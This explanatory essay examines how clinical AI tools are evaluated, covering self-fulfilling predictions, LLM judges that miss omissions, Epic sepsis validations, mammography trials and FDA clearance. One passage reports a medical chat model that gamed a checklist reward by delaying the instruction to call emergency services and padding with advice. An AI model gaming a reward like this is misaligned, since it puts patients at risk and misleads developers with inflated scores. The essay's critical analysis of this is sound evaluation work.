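Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital uses a model to predict survival and offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance is at least 10%. The model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they do not get ECMO, and they die. When the developer retrains the model on these deaths, the prediction falls to 0%. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital won't find out because it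 doesn't offer them the treatment.

This kind of harm can occur without retraining. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only the patients who are likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so these patients no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited.

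In an invented example, half of the patients have slow tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival with fast tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival overall | 50% | 40% |
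| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With only two groups, slow and fast tumours, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of those who died who had fast tumours. In an example with 100 patients in each group, if everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the 100 survivors had slow tumours and 60 of the 100 who died had fast ones, so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, the shares are 60 of 80 and 80 of 120, which average 0.71. The model now better separates survivors from those who died because the policy lowered survival among patients with fast tumours, who were already less likely to survive.

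A model's AUC can also fall when the model helps patients. Suppose a hospital gives no preventive treatment, and 40% of its high-risk patients and 10% of its low-risk patients have heart attacks. It then introduces a model and treats the high-risk half, whose rate falls to 20%. Heart attacks fall from 25% to 15% overall, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer together. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the harmful radiotherapy model and withdraw the helpful heart attack model.

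van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a rise in the AUC indicates harm. It depends on whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, and on whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one. Their rules apply only if the mix of patients stays the same and doctors had treated everyone alike before, which is uncommon. In their simulations, though, harmful models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

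In the same simplified setting, Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has had no effect on the outcome it predicts. Either doctors treat patients as they did before, or they have changed treatment only for patients whose outcome does not depend on the treatment. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of those patients survived once the hospital acted on the prediction, so the model was no longer well calibrated.

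A model that stays well calibrated can still be useful for treatment decisions, so Van Amsterdam and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that such a model is useless for them. If the hospital had stopped radiotherapy for slow tumours instead, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, and the model would have remained well calibrated. But half of the patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not improve their survival.

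It is also hard to tell why a model has lost calibration. If fewer patients survive than the model predicted, the tool may be harming them, or the hospital may be admitting sicker patients. If fewer patients have heart attacks than predicted, the model may have been wrong from the start, or it may have helped doctors prevent some heart attacks.

Some self-fulfilling predictions harm nobody but still prevent learning. If doctors stop treating a patient because a model predicts death, and the patient would have died anyway, the prediction did not change the outcome. But the record looks the same as that of a patient whom treatment would have saved. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that both cases must count as self-fulfilling, because doctors cannot learn in either case whether the prediction was right.

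### Whether reviewers can supply the missing labels

When nobody can observe an outcome, experts can estimate it. If doctors withdraw life-sustaining treatment, for example, nobody can see whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a case study in predicting neurological recovery, evaluates a model separately on patients whose outcomes are known and patients whose outcomes are not. For the second group, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened, treating them as useful but imperfect. Keeping the two results separate is sensible because agreeing with an expert's guess is weaker evidence than predicting what really happened.

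De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling gaps in the labels with experts' decisions in cases where the experts are consistent. If nearly every doctor would send a certain kind of patient home without a test, the developer could assume these patients are healthy. This works if the doctors are right, but if they all miss the same unusual form of a disease, the model will learn to miss it too.

Experts also disagree. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists judged which of an AI system's warnings were meaningful. Although they used the same guidelines and transcripts, their agreement was only slight to fair, so the system's measured accuracy depended on whose judgments were used as the labels.

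Even routine clinical documents can be poor labels. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The standard was strict, since a good short note can leave out much of what people said. Still, training an AI scribe to imitate these notes would also teach it to leave things out.

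Expert review is too slow for systems that write millions of notes, so companies increasingly use AI judges, which are language models that grade another system's output. Fox and colleagues tested how well eight designs of judge find errors. They built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, which was either a missing fact from the consultation or an added or altered one. Depending on the design, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, and in 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission. Guessing would achieve 50%.

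This weakness is serious because omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in three published audits of AI scribes. Rewording the judge's instructions or combining several votes did not solve the problem. Having the judge list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note helped. The more sensitive of two methods that did this flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the intact ones. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors, so doctors may be less prone than the judges to missing omissions.

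Suppose a hospital applies this better method to 10,000 notes, 500 of which have a serious omission. It would flag about 185 of the 500, along with 589 intact notes. Clinicians who read the flagged notes would find many real problems, so the judge would help them choose which notes to review. It would be much worse as a source of labels, because it would mark about 315 incomplete notes as complete.

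Abou Mrad and colleagues explain how these wrong labels can affect care. Once a team uses a judge's scores to choose a scribe's instructions or to train the scribe, the judge is part of the intervention. Suppose one set of instructions produces long notes, of which 5% contain an invented detail and 1% omit a safety instruction. Another set produces short notes, of which 2% contain an invented detail and 4% omit a safety instruction. A judge that catches 90% of the inventions and none of the omissions will flag 4.5% of the long notes and 1.8% of the short ones. The team will choose the short notes, which have a better quality score but four times as many dangerous omissions. If it then retrains the scribe on the judge's scores, omissions may become even more common.

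The judge's scores also depend heavily on details of its design. In one audit of commercial scribes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. In another study, developers trained a model for medical consultations with a reward that added up points from a checklist. The model could delay the decisive instruction, such as telling someone to call emergency services, and recover the lost points by giving more advice. Its answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's on physician-written criteria that the developers had kept out of training. The study did not measure harm to patients.

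Using several judges has limited benefit because models from different companies can share errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians review a random sample of the outputs the judge passed, since a judge cannot refer errors to them that it does not recognise. They also recommend comparing the changed system with the old one on cases not used in development. The assessors should not know which system produced each output or how the judge scored it. AI judges can help developers find promising changes but cannot replace an independent test.

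### Separating the tool's effect from the patient's risk

Some methods try to correct for the effect of treatment. A developer can train a model to estimate each patient's risk under each possible treatment, which Balcarcel and colleagues call prediction under intervention. In the naive updating example, such a model would ideally give two risks, 40% without treatment and 10% with it, so successful treatment would no longer make the patients seem safe.

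To estimate both risks, the developer needs data on similar patients who did and did not get the treatment. If doctors treat everyone who scores above 20%, there are no untreated high-risk patients to learn from. Older data may include some, but Liley and colleagues point out that it can be hard to tell whether an old model has become inaccurate because treatment changed the outcomes or because the patients or the disease changed.

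The developer also has to know why doctors treated some patients and not others. Suppose half of the patients look worse at the bedside in a way that the records do not show. Their risk of a bad outcome is 60% without treatment and 15% with it. For the other half, it is 20% and 5%. The averages are again 40% and 10%, so treatment cuts the risk by three-quarters. But if doctors treat only the patients who look worse, the records will show bad outcomes in 15% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones. The treatment will appear to cut the risk by only a quarter, and more data of the same kind will not correct this.

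*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, which is a simpler but partial remedy. The developer could also learn from patients who were treated despite a poor prediction. Both methods leave less data to learn from, and doctors probably persist with patients who seem stronger than the model predicts, so these patients' survival may not be representative of everyone else's.

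A developer can test whether predictions change outcomes. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose assigning predictions at random and comparing what happens. Patients given high scores and patients given low scores are then alike on average, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would explain must come from the predictions. Comparing real predictions would not work, because patients with high scores should have more bad outcomes even if nobody acts on the scores.

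They also derive the approximate number of cases needed in each group. If a₀ is the rate of the outcome after one prediction and a₁ the rate after the other, the number for a 5% significance level is:

n = 3.84 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²]

If the rates are 40% and 10%, this gives 16 cases in each group. If they are 40% and 38%, it gives about 4,570. These numbers are too low for a reliable test, because a typical result would only just reach significance and the test would miss the effect about half the time. The trial formula used earlier, with 80% power, gives 29 and about 9,300. Gower-Winter and Krempl emphasise that some effects are too small to detect with any practical number of cases. They tried the method on data from an online clothing shop, where the position of a recommended item slightly affected whether men clicked on it. The test detected this effect in only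 about half of the samples of 100,000.

In a hospital, the test could be dangerous because a random score might lead doctors to send a very sick patient home. It would be easier to defend if the decision were minor or if doctors had no good reason to prefer one option. The test also does not allow for outcomes that arrive late, and it can miss effects that cancel out. If a high score helped some patients and harmed as many others, the average outcomes could be the same. A negative result therefore does not prove that a hospital's records are safe for retraining.

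Other remedies keep some outcomes free of the tool's influence, for example by using a hold-out group. Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. also recommend randomised trials that compare whole clinical teams.

### When the truth arrives independently

Learning from use is most promising for tools that recognise something already present. For example, an AI system may read a scan of a lump a few days before a pathologist examines tissue from it. The system's answer does not change whether the lump is cancer, and the pathologist can make a diagnosis without seeing that answer. The hospital can therefore check the system's answers against diagnoses soon after each scan, and use the mistakes it finds to improve the next version.

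The decision to take the biopsy must not depend on the system, or the labels will be selective again. This condition is met if every patient with a certain kind of lump already gets a biopsy. Otherwise, the hospital may have to follow up the patients the system cleared and wait to see whether cancer appears. It cannot biopsy healthy people just to get labels, so when a tool screens the general population, the hospital will usually discover its false alarms much sooner than its misses.

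A model that predicts the future can also learn safely from its records if nobody acts on its predictions. Liley and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE II, which predicts the risks of heart surgery. Doctors can use it to tell patients what to expect without basing a recommendation on it. But if patients refuse surgery because of the predicted risk, the records will contain outcomes only for those who went ahead.

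Urine tests for infection come close to meeting all the conditions. *Battling Antibiotic Resistance* (2019) evaluates a model that could help doctors decide whether to prescribe antibiotics for a suspected urinary tract infection. When a doctor sends a urine sample to the laboratory, the result shows whether bacteria are present, whatever the doctor prescribed while waiting for it. The researchers could therefore compare prescribing rules without guessing at missing labels. But doctors sent samples in only about 15% of initial consultations, and the patients they chose to test may differ from the rest. Testing a random sample of the other patients would show whether the model works for them too, and would cost little more than the laboratory fees.

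## Testing a clinical tool before it affects care

The records of a clinical tool in use can mislead its developer, so much of the evidence has to come from tests that start before then. Developers and hospitals can run these tests in five stages: check the finished model on data kept sealed during development, try it on patients from other hospitals, run it on live data without showing clinicians the results, study clinicians who use it, and run a randomised trial that measures patients' health. The later stages cost more and take longer, and some tools that do well in the earlier stages fail in the later ones.

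### Sealed test sets

A developer with one collection of patient records usually builds the model on part of it and sets the rest aside. In Scientific American, Berisha and Liss call the reserved part a "lockbox", because nobody should look inside until the model is finished. Their example is a program that recognises dementia from speech. The developer trains it on some recordings and their diagnoses, then counts how often the finished program classifies the reserved recordings correctly.

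The count will be too high if information about the reserved cases reaches the model, a problem known as data leakage. This can happen through carelessness. If recordings of the same person end up in both parts, the model may recognise the voice instead of the disease. Berisha and Liss describe a less obvious kind, in which a researcher tests the model on the reserved cases, finds the accuracy disappointing, adjusts the model and tests it again. The test cases have then helped to choose the model, so its final score partly reflects luck with those particular cases.

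Luck affects scores more in a small test. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of a program, each of which gives the correct answer for 70% of people. With 100 test cases, chance typically shifts a score by 4.6 percentage points, and the best of the 20 scores would average about 79%. With 10,000 test cases, the best score would average about 71%. Real versions of one program make many of the same mistakes, so the best score would be inflated less, but the inflation would still shrink as the test grew.

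This helps to explain why Berisha and Liss found that the accuracy reported in published research falls as datasets grow, even though more data should make a model more accurate, or at least no worse. Publication bias contributes too, because researchers tend to publish only their stronger results. If many teams built programs that did no better than a coin toss and tested them on 50 people, about one team in ten would still get at least 60% right. With 500 people, almost none would, so high accuracy in a small study is a reason for suspicion.

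Even a test set kept fully separate during development comes from the same source as the training data. It can show that the model works for new patients from that source, but not that it works elsewhere. It also cannot reveal an error that affects all the data, such as a poor definition of the disease.

### How the Epic Sepsis Model did at other hospitals

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Jercich writes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

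Three years later, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published an independent evaluation of Epic's model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

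The model identified 843 cases, but doctors had already recognised most of them. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each one the alert might have helped.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals bill inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis from the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. A test designed this way can give the model credit for a high score that appears when the doctor already suspects sepsis. A sealed test set would have had the same labels and timing, so it would not have exposed either problem, however many patients it included.

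Epic disputed the findings, telling Jercich's publication, Healthcare IT News, that the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals should tune the threshold for each type of user. Hospitals do need to do this, but it would not fix the model's poor performance. The AUC measures performance across all thresholds, and a higher threshold would have missed more cases than the 67% the model already missed. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients. That is fair, but hospitals would have had to deal with the other 6,788 alerts.

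Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues looked more closely at timing in a later Michigan study. They calculated the AUC for 77,000 adults several times, each time counting only scores from before a certain point (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

| Who tested the first version | How the test handled timing | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | Dated sepsis from the clinician's response | 0.76–0.83 |
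| Wong, Otles and colleagues | Left out alerts that came after the clinician's response | 0.63 |
| Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues | Counted scores from the whole stay | 0.87 |
| Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues | Counted only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues | Counted only scores before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The researchers suspect that the health records partly reflected the doctors' own suspicions. The model's first version used antibiotics as an input, as Wong and colleagues noted in 2026. Once a doctor has ordered antibiotics, the model can easily give a high score, but the doctor no longer needs the warning. Some of the fall from 0.87 to 0.53 is unavoidable, since any illness is harder to predict before its signs appear. But the model was barely better than chance in those early hours, when an alert could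 do the most good.

Results elsewhere varied but were often poor. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model's first version caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments in Houston, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that uses a different statistical method and that hospitals can train on their own past patients. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that Epic had also adopted an international definition of sepsis, chosen with doctors' help. At the four health systems in the 2026 study, the new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis,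 the new version still reached 0.80 to 0.90. This is good evidence that Epic fixed much of the timing problem, although hospitals had used the faulty version for years before Epic replaced it.

Some tools work well at new sites from the start. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test on 115,973 past cases from five screening services. The software detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, and it remained accurate at all five services. It would also have called back 6.5% of women for more tests, compared with the reader's 5.5%. Because the cases were in the past, the test could not measure how radiologists would have used the software's answers.

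### Running the tool silently

Old records can give a model information sooner than it would arrive in practice. For example, a record may show a blood result at the time a nurse took the sample, even though the laboratory reported it two hours later. In silent running, the tool processes live patients' data as it arrives, so it can use only the information available at that point. Staff do not see the output, so it cannot change the outcomes that researchers later compare it with.

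Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern United States, tested the second Epic model this way before deciding whether to use it. Sayon Dutta and colleagues describe the test in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They trained the model on about 250,000 of the group's own encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024, it silently scored patients in 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals.

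At a threshold of 9, the model would have caught 82% of the sepsis cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. It would also have flagged 21% of all encounters, or about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals, of whom about 29 would have had sepsis. Before any nurse has to answer an alert, a manager can use such figures to decide whether the hospital has enough nurses to respond. The AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, so a hospital might reasonably switch the alerts on only in the emergency department.

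Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the second version depended on doctors' suspicions. Excluding scores from after doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUC under the definition of sepsis used to train the model. They concluded that performance was not significantly lower before doctors recognised sepsis. But when they kept only scores from before the first lactic acid test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The second version's accuracy may therefore still depend partly on doctors' suspicions.

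A hospital can also use silent data to test alert settings. Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting on their Boston data, the hourly AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, and muting then hides the later, correct alert. Muting may still be worthwhile at a hospital where staff would otherwise ignore every alert, but the hospital should first simulate it on its own data.

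Running a tool silently is much easier before a hospital depends on it. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the Epic model silently side by side, but the hospitals they studied already relied on the alerts for patient care. A silent test also cannot show how clinicians would respond, so Dutta and colleagues warn that good silent performance does not necessarily mean that patients will benefit.

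### Studying clinicians who use the tool

Once staff can see a tool's output, its effect depends on what they do with it. Researchers can measure this by having staff use the tool on cases with known answers, as in the mammography experiments on automation bias. Such studies are quick, but the participants know that their decisions won't harm any patients, and they use the tool for hours instead of months.

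Studies done during ordinary work are more realistic, but their design can distort the result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) re-examines an experiment in which a judge in Wisconsin saw a computer's risk score for even-numbered cases but not for odd-numbered ones. This design assumes that the judge handled each case independently of the others. But people prefer to work consistently, so someone who sees a score only half the time may ignore it altogether.

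In the simplest version of Raji and Liu's mathematical model, people follow a tool's advice only if they have seen it in more than a certain share of past cases. Suppose that share is 60%. A study that shows doctors the advice for half of their patients will find no effect. If the hospital then shows it for every patient, the doctors will start to follow it, and the hospital will learn only then whether the advice helps or harms. Raji and Liu also model people following warnings less when they get more than they can handle, and trusting a tool less after seeing it make mistakes. The alert threshold in a study can therefore change how closely staff follow the tool.

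Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving each clinician the tool for all patients or for none. They can also vary the share of patients for whom each clinician has the tool, to see whether that share matters. Raji and Liu's evidence is theory and simulations based on one judge's cases, so nobody knows how large the distortion is in hospitals, though it is plausible because the same nurse answers alerts about many patients.

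Without random assignment, even a large study in real wards can be hard to interpret. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* discusses a study of TREWS, another sepsis alert, in five hospitals. After statistical adjustment, mortality among 6,877 patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But clinicians decided which alerts to confirm quickly. They may have responded faster on quiet shifts, when patients got better care anyway, or to patients whose illness was easier to recognise and treat.

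Comparing a hospital before and after it introduces a tool can mislead for a different reason, because staff who are looking harder for sepsis may also diagnose milder cases. Dutta and colleagues discuss one such study, which found that the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from the Epic model. Suppose 15 of 100 patients diagnosed with sepsis die. After the alerts begin, doctors also diagnose 50 milder cases, and one of those patients dies. The death rate falls from 15% to 11%, even though the alerts haven't saved anyone.

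### Two generations of mammography software

A randomised trial removes these differences between groups, except those that arise by chance. The history of software for reading mammograms shows what can happen when a tool spreads without such a trial.

The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammograms in 1998. The software marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again. In early tests on mammograms from women with known cancers, it marked many tumours that radiologists had overlooked. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began paying extra for it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for about three-quarters of Medicare screening mammograms. But only about five in 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, so nearly all the marks radiologists saw in daily work were false alarms.

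*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities had installed computer-aided detection software. After installation, radiologists recalled more healthy women, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Radiologists also caught a slightly larger share of cancers, but chance could explain that increase. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared digital mammograms read with and without the software, 625,625 in all, and found no benefit from using it. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both ways, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it.

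Neither study was randomised, so the women whose scans radiologists read with the software may have differed from the others. Comparing the same radiologists with and without the software makes some other explanations less likely. A trial would have been much more useful around 2000, before most facilities had bought the software, than in 2015.

Researchers in Sweden tested newer software in a randomised trial called MASAI. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that they assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the Swedish programme, two radiologists normally read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10, as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those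 scored 10.

The researchers analysed the results in stages. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women showed that screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference just missed statistical significance, but it reassured the researchers that the new system was not finding fewer cancers. The interim results also showed that AI had cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

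*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results in January 2026. The table compares them with the results of the older software.

| Study | Sensitivity without software | Sensitivity with software | Specificity without software | Specificity with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues, 2007 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
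| Lehman and colleagues, 2015 | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Gommers and colleagues, 2026 | 73.8% | 80.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The figures are comparable within each row but not between rows. The American researchers followed women for one year and the Swedish researchers for two. The longer follow-up gave missed cancers more time to appear, which made the Swedish sensitivity look lower.

The Swedish rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.031 according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors. The size of the benefit to the women is less certain. In this trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers radiologists found at screening divided by the number found at screening or in the next two years. The published rates imply that they found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening with AI and 5.0 without it. If cancers had appeared between screenings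 at the same rate in both groups, the extra detections alone would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Doctors would probably have found some of the extra cancers later, when they were harder to treat, but others may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm.

Cancers that appear between screenings are therefore a better sign of whether screening misses dangerous tumours. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (about 93), a fall of 12%. Chance typically shifts such a difference by about 13 cancers, so a gap of 11 is not evidence of a real fall. The trial was designed mainly to check that AI did not raise the rate by more than a preset margin, and it showed this. AusDoc reports larger falls in some dangerous kinds of cancer, including 27% for one group of more aggressive tumours, but these figures are based on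 fewer cases.

The trial gives strong evidence that radiologists in Sweden can do much less reading without missing more cancers. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would have taken far more women and many more years. The result also doesn't carry over directly to the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each scan, so there is no second reading to eliminate. Because the Swedish researchers used newer software in a different way, we can't tell from their trial whether the software or the way they used it made the difference.

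### How many devices reach a trial

Few AI devices are tested on patient outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence on every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence the researchers found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
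| Results on the public trial register | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication from the trial | 12 | 0.9% |
| A trial mainly about patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes here include death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to carry out daily activities. Most of the 34 trials measured something else, usually diagnostic accuracy. Companies sponsored 32 of them, and only nine enrolled more than 500 people. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials. Cajas Ordóñez told AuntMinnie for *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* that the team had expected little evidence, but more than three trials.

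The true number is probably higher than three. The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's public summaries and automated searches for published papers. They could miss a trial that a university ran abroad, as in Sweden, if the FDA summary did not cite it and the paper's abstract did not name the product. They also did not look for unregistered studies, and companies do not publish all their tests. However, the survey leaves out software that hospitals use without FDA clearance, such as the first Epic Sepsis Model.

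Other surveys also found few randomised trials, although their counts differ. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found randomised trials for six. An earlier survey, which MedTech Dive reported on, found 22 randomised trials among 292 devices with validation data. Some of the difference probably comes from where the researchers looked and what they counted.

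### Clearance by similarity

The law does not usually require such a trial. Most AI devices (96.7% of the 691 in the survey) reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Makers of new kinds of moderate-risk devices can instead apply for De Novo review, with evidence of safety and effectiveness that doesn't rely on an earlier product. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

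Comparing a new device with an earlier one saves work when there is good evidence for the earlier device. If there is none, the new device may also lack it. Suppose a company gets clearance for software that finds lung nodules as accurately as an older program, which was cleared for matching a still older one. If nobody tested whether the oldest program helped patients, the three clearances provide no evidence that it did.

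Accuracy could also slip from one generation to the next. If the original program detected 90% of nodules and each successor only had to come within two percentage points of the one before, the fifth successor could detect as few as 80%. FDA reviewers can ask for performance data and would probably notice a large drop, but comparing each product only with its immediate predecessor makes a slow decline easier to miss.

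The amount of testing varies a good deal under this system. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 68.6% of applications described an analysis of past patients and 8.6% a formal clinical trial. The other 22.8% reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to an earlier device.

Companies have little financial reason to do more. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that investors reward FDA clearance and that insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that the devices improve health. A trial may also take so long that the company replaces the software before the results arrive.

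A stricter regulatory route would not solve the problem by itself. The old mammography software went through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding process, and still spread for years before large studies found no benefit. The FDA had evidence that the software could find cancers but lacked evidence about how radiologists would perform with it in everyday screening.

### Whether every tool needs an outcome trial

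Demanding an outcome trial for every device would be unreasonable. Doctors do not expect one for each new thermometer. If software measures the size of a tumour as accurately as a radiologist does, and doctors use the measurement in the same way as before, patients should fare about the same. An accuracy study would then be enough, and a trial would only add delay and expense.

This argument depends on the tool leaving the rest of care unchanged. It holds for many measuring tools and for software that produces clearer images. It is much weaker for a tool that determines which patients get attention, such as a sepsis alert, because the benefit depends on what staff do with the warning and what they neglect to respond to it. The old mammography software proved to be more than a simple second look, though it might have seemed like one.

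Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort the 1,357 devices by risk or by how independently they act, so their survey cannot show how many needed an outcome trial. They also did not compare AI devices with other medical devices, which may have similar gaps. Reading their figure of 0.2% as the share of necessary trials that companies carried out therefore overstates the problem. But if only one device in ten, or about 136, needed such a trial, the three that had one would still be only 2% of them. If the researchers had also missed nine trials for every one they found, the share would be 22%.

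The FDA and the companies watch for problems after release, and Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that some of this monitoring is not public. They cite a study of 950 AI devices in which 6% had been linked to recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. Recalls are good at removing products that malfunction, but they would probably not remove a product that works as designed and doesn't help patients. The old mammography software was never recalled for failing to help.

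The researchers propose testing every device on varied past data before clearance, then in a study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and finally in a trial that measures the health of at least 2,000 patients. The first step is cheap and hard to object to, but 2,000 patients would often be too few for the last. With 1,000 patients in each arm, a trial could reliably detect a fall in a bad outcome from 10% to about 6.5%, but few tools are likely to prevent a third of bad outcomes. A fixed minimum would also burden makers of simple measuring software, while letting makers of sepsis alerts run trials too small to show whether the alerts save lives.

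Large trials would make more sense for tools that change who gets treated, especially if many hospitals plan to use them or false alarms can lead to harmful procedures. One good trial could support several similar products if each were as accurate as the tested product and hospitals used it the same way. A company whose software scores mammograms as accurately as the product in the Swedish trial might reasonably rely on that trial to justify having one radiologist read most scans. It would need new evidence before letting the software clear scans that no radiologist had read.

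## Running experiments on patients in ordinary care

Large medical trials can take years, while technology companies test a change in a week or two. Hospitals already have some of the equipment for faster trials, since their record systems can show different alerts to different groups of patients and store the outcomes. Getting permission is harder. A company can rely on its terms of service, but a hospital has to meet several conditions before it randomly assigns patients to different care.

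### What a hospital needs before it starts

Doctors can assign patients to different options at random only when there is real uncertainty about which is better, a condition ethicists call equipoise. They owe each patient the best care they know of, so good evidence must not already favour one option, though they may still have hunches. A consumer AI company faces no such restriction and can test a version it expects users to like less if it might earn more money.

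The hospital also has to decide whether the test is research. The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human participants, covers studies intended to produce "generalizable knowledge". A hospital that compares two reminder letters to improve its own service is usually doing quality improvement, which the rule does not cover. The distinction depends on the test's purpose, which is a poor guide to its risk. Changing a drug dose to improve local care could be much riskier than a research study of reminder letters.

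If the test is research, an ethics committee reviews it before it begins. The committee checks that the risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, that the researchers choose participants fairly, and that they ask for consent properly.

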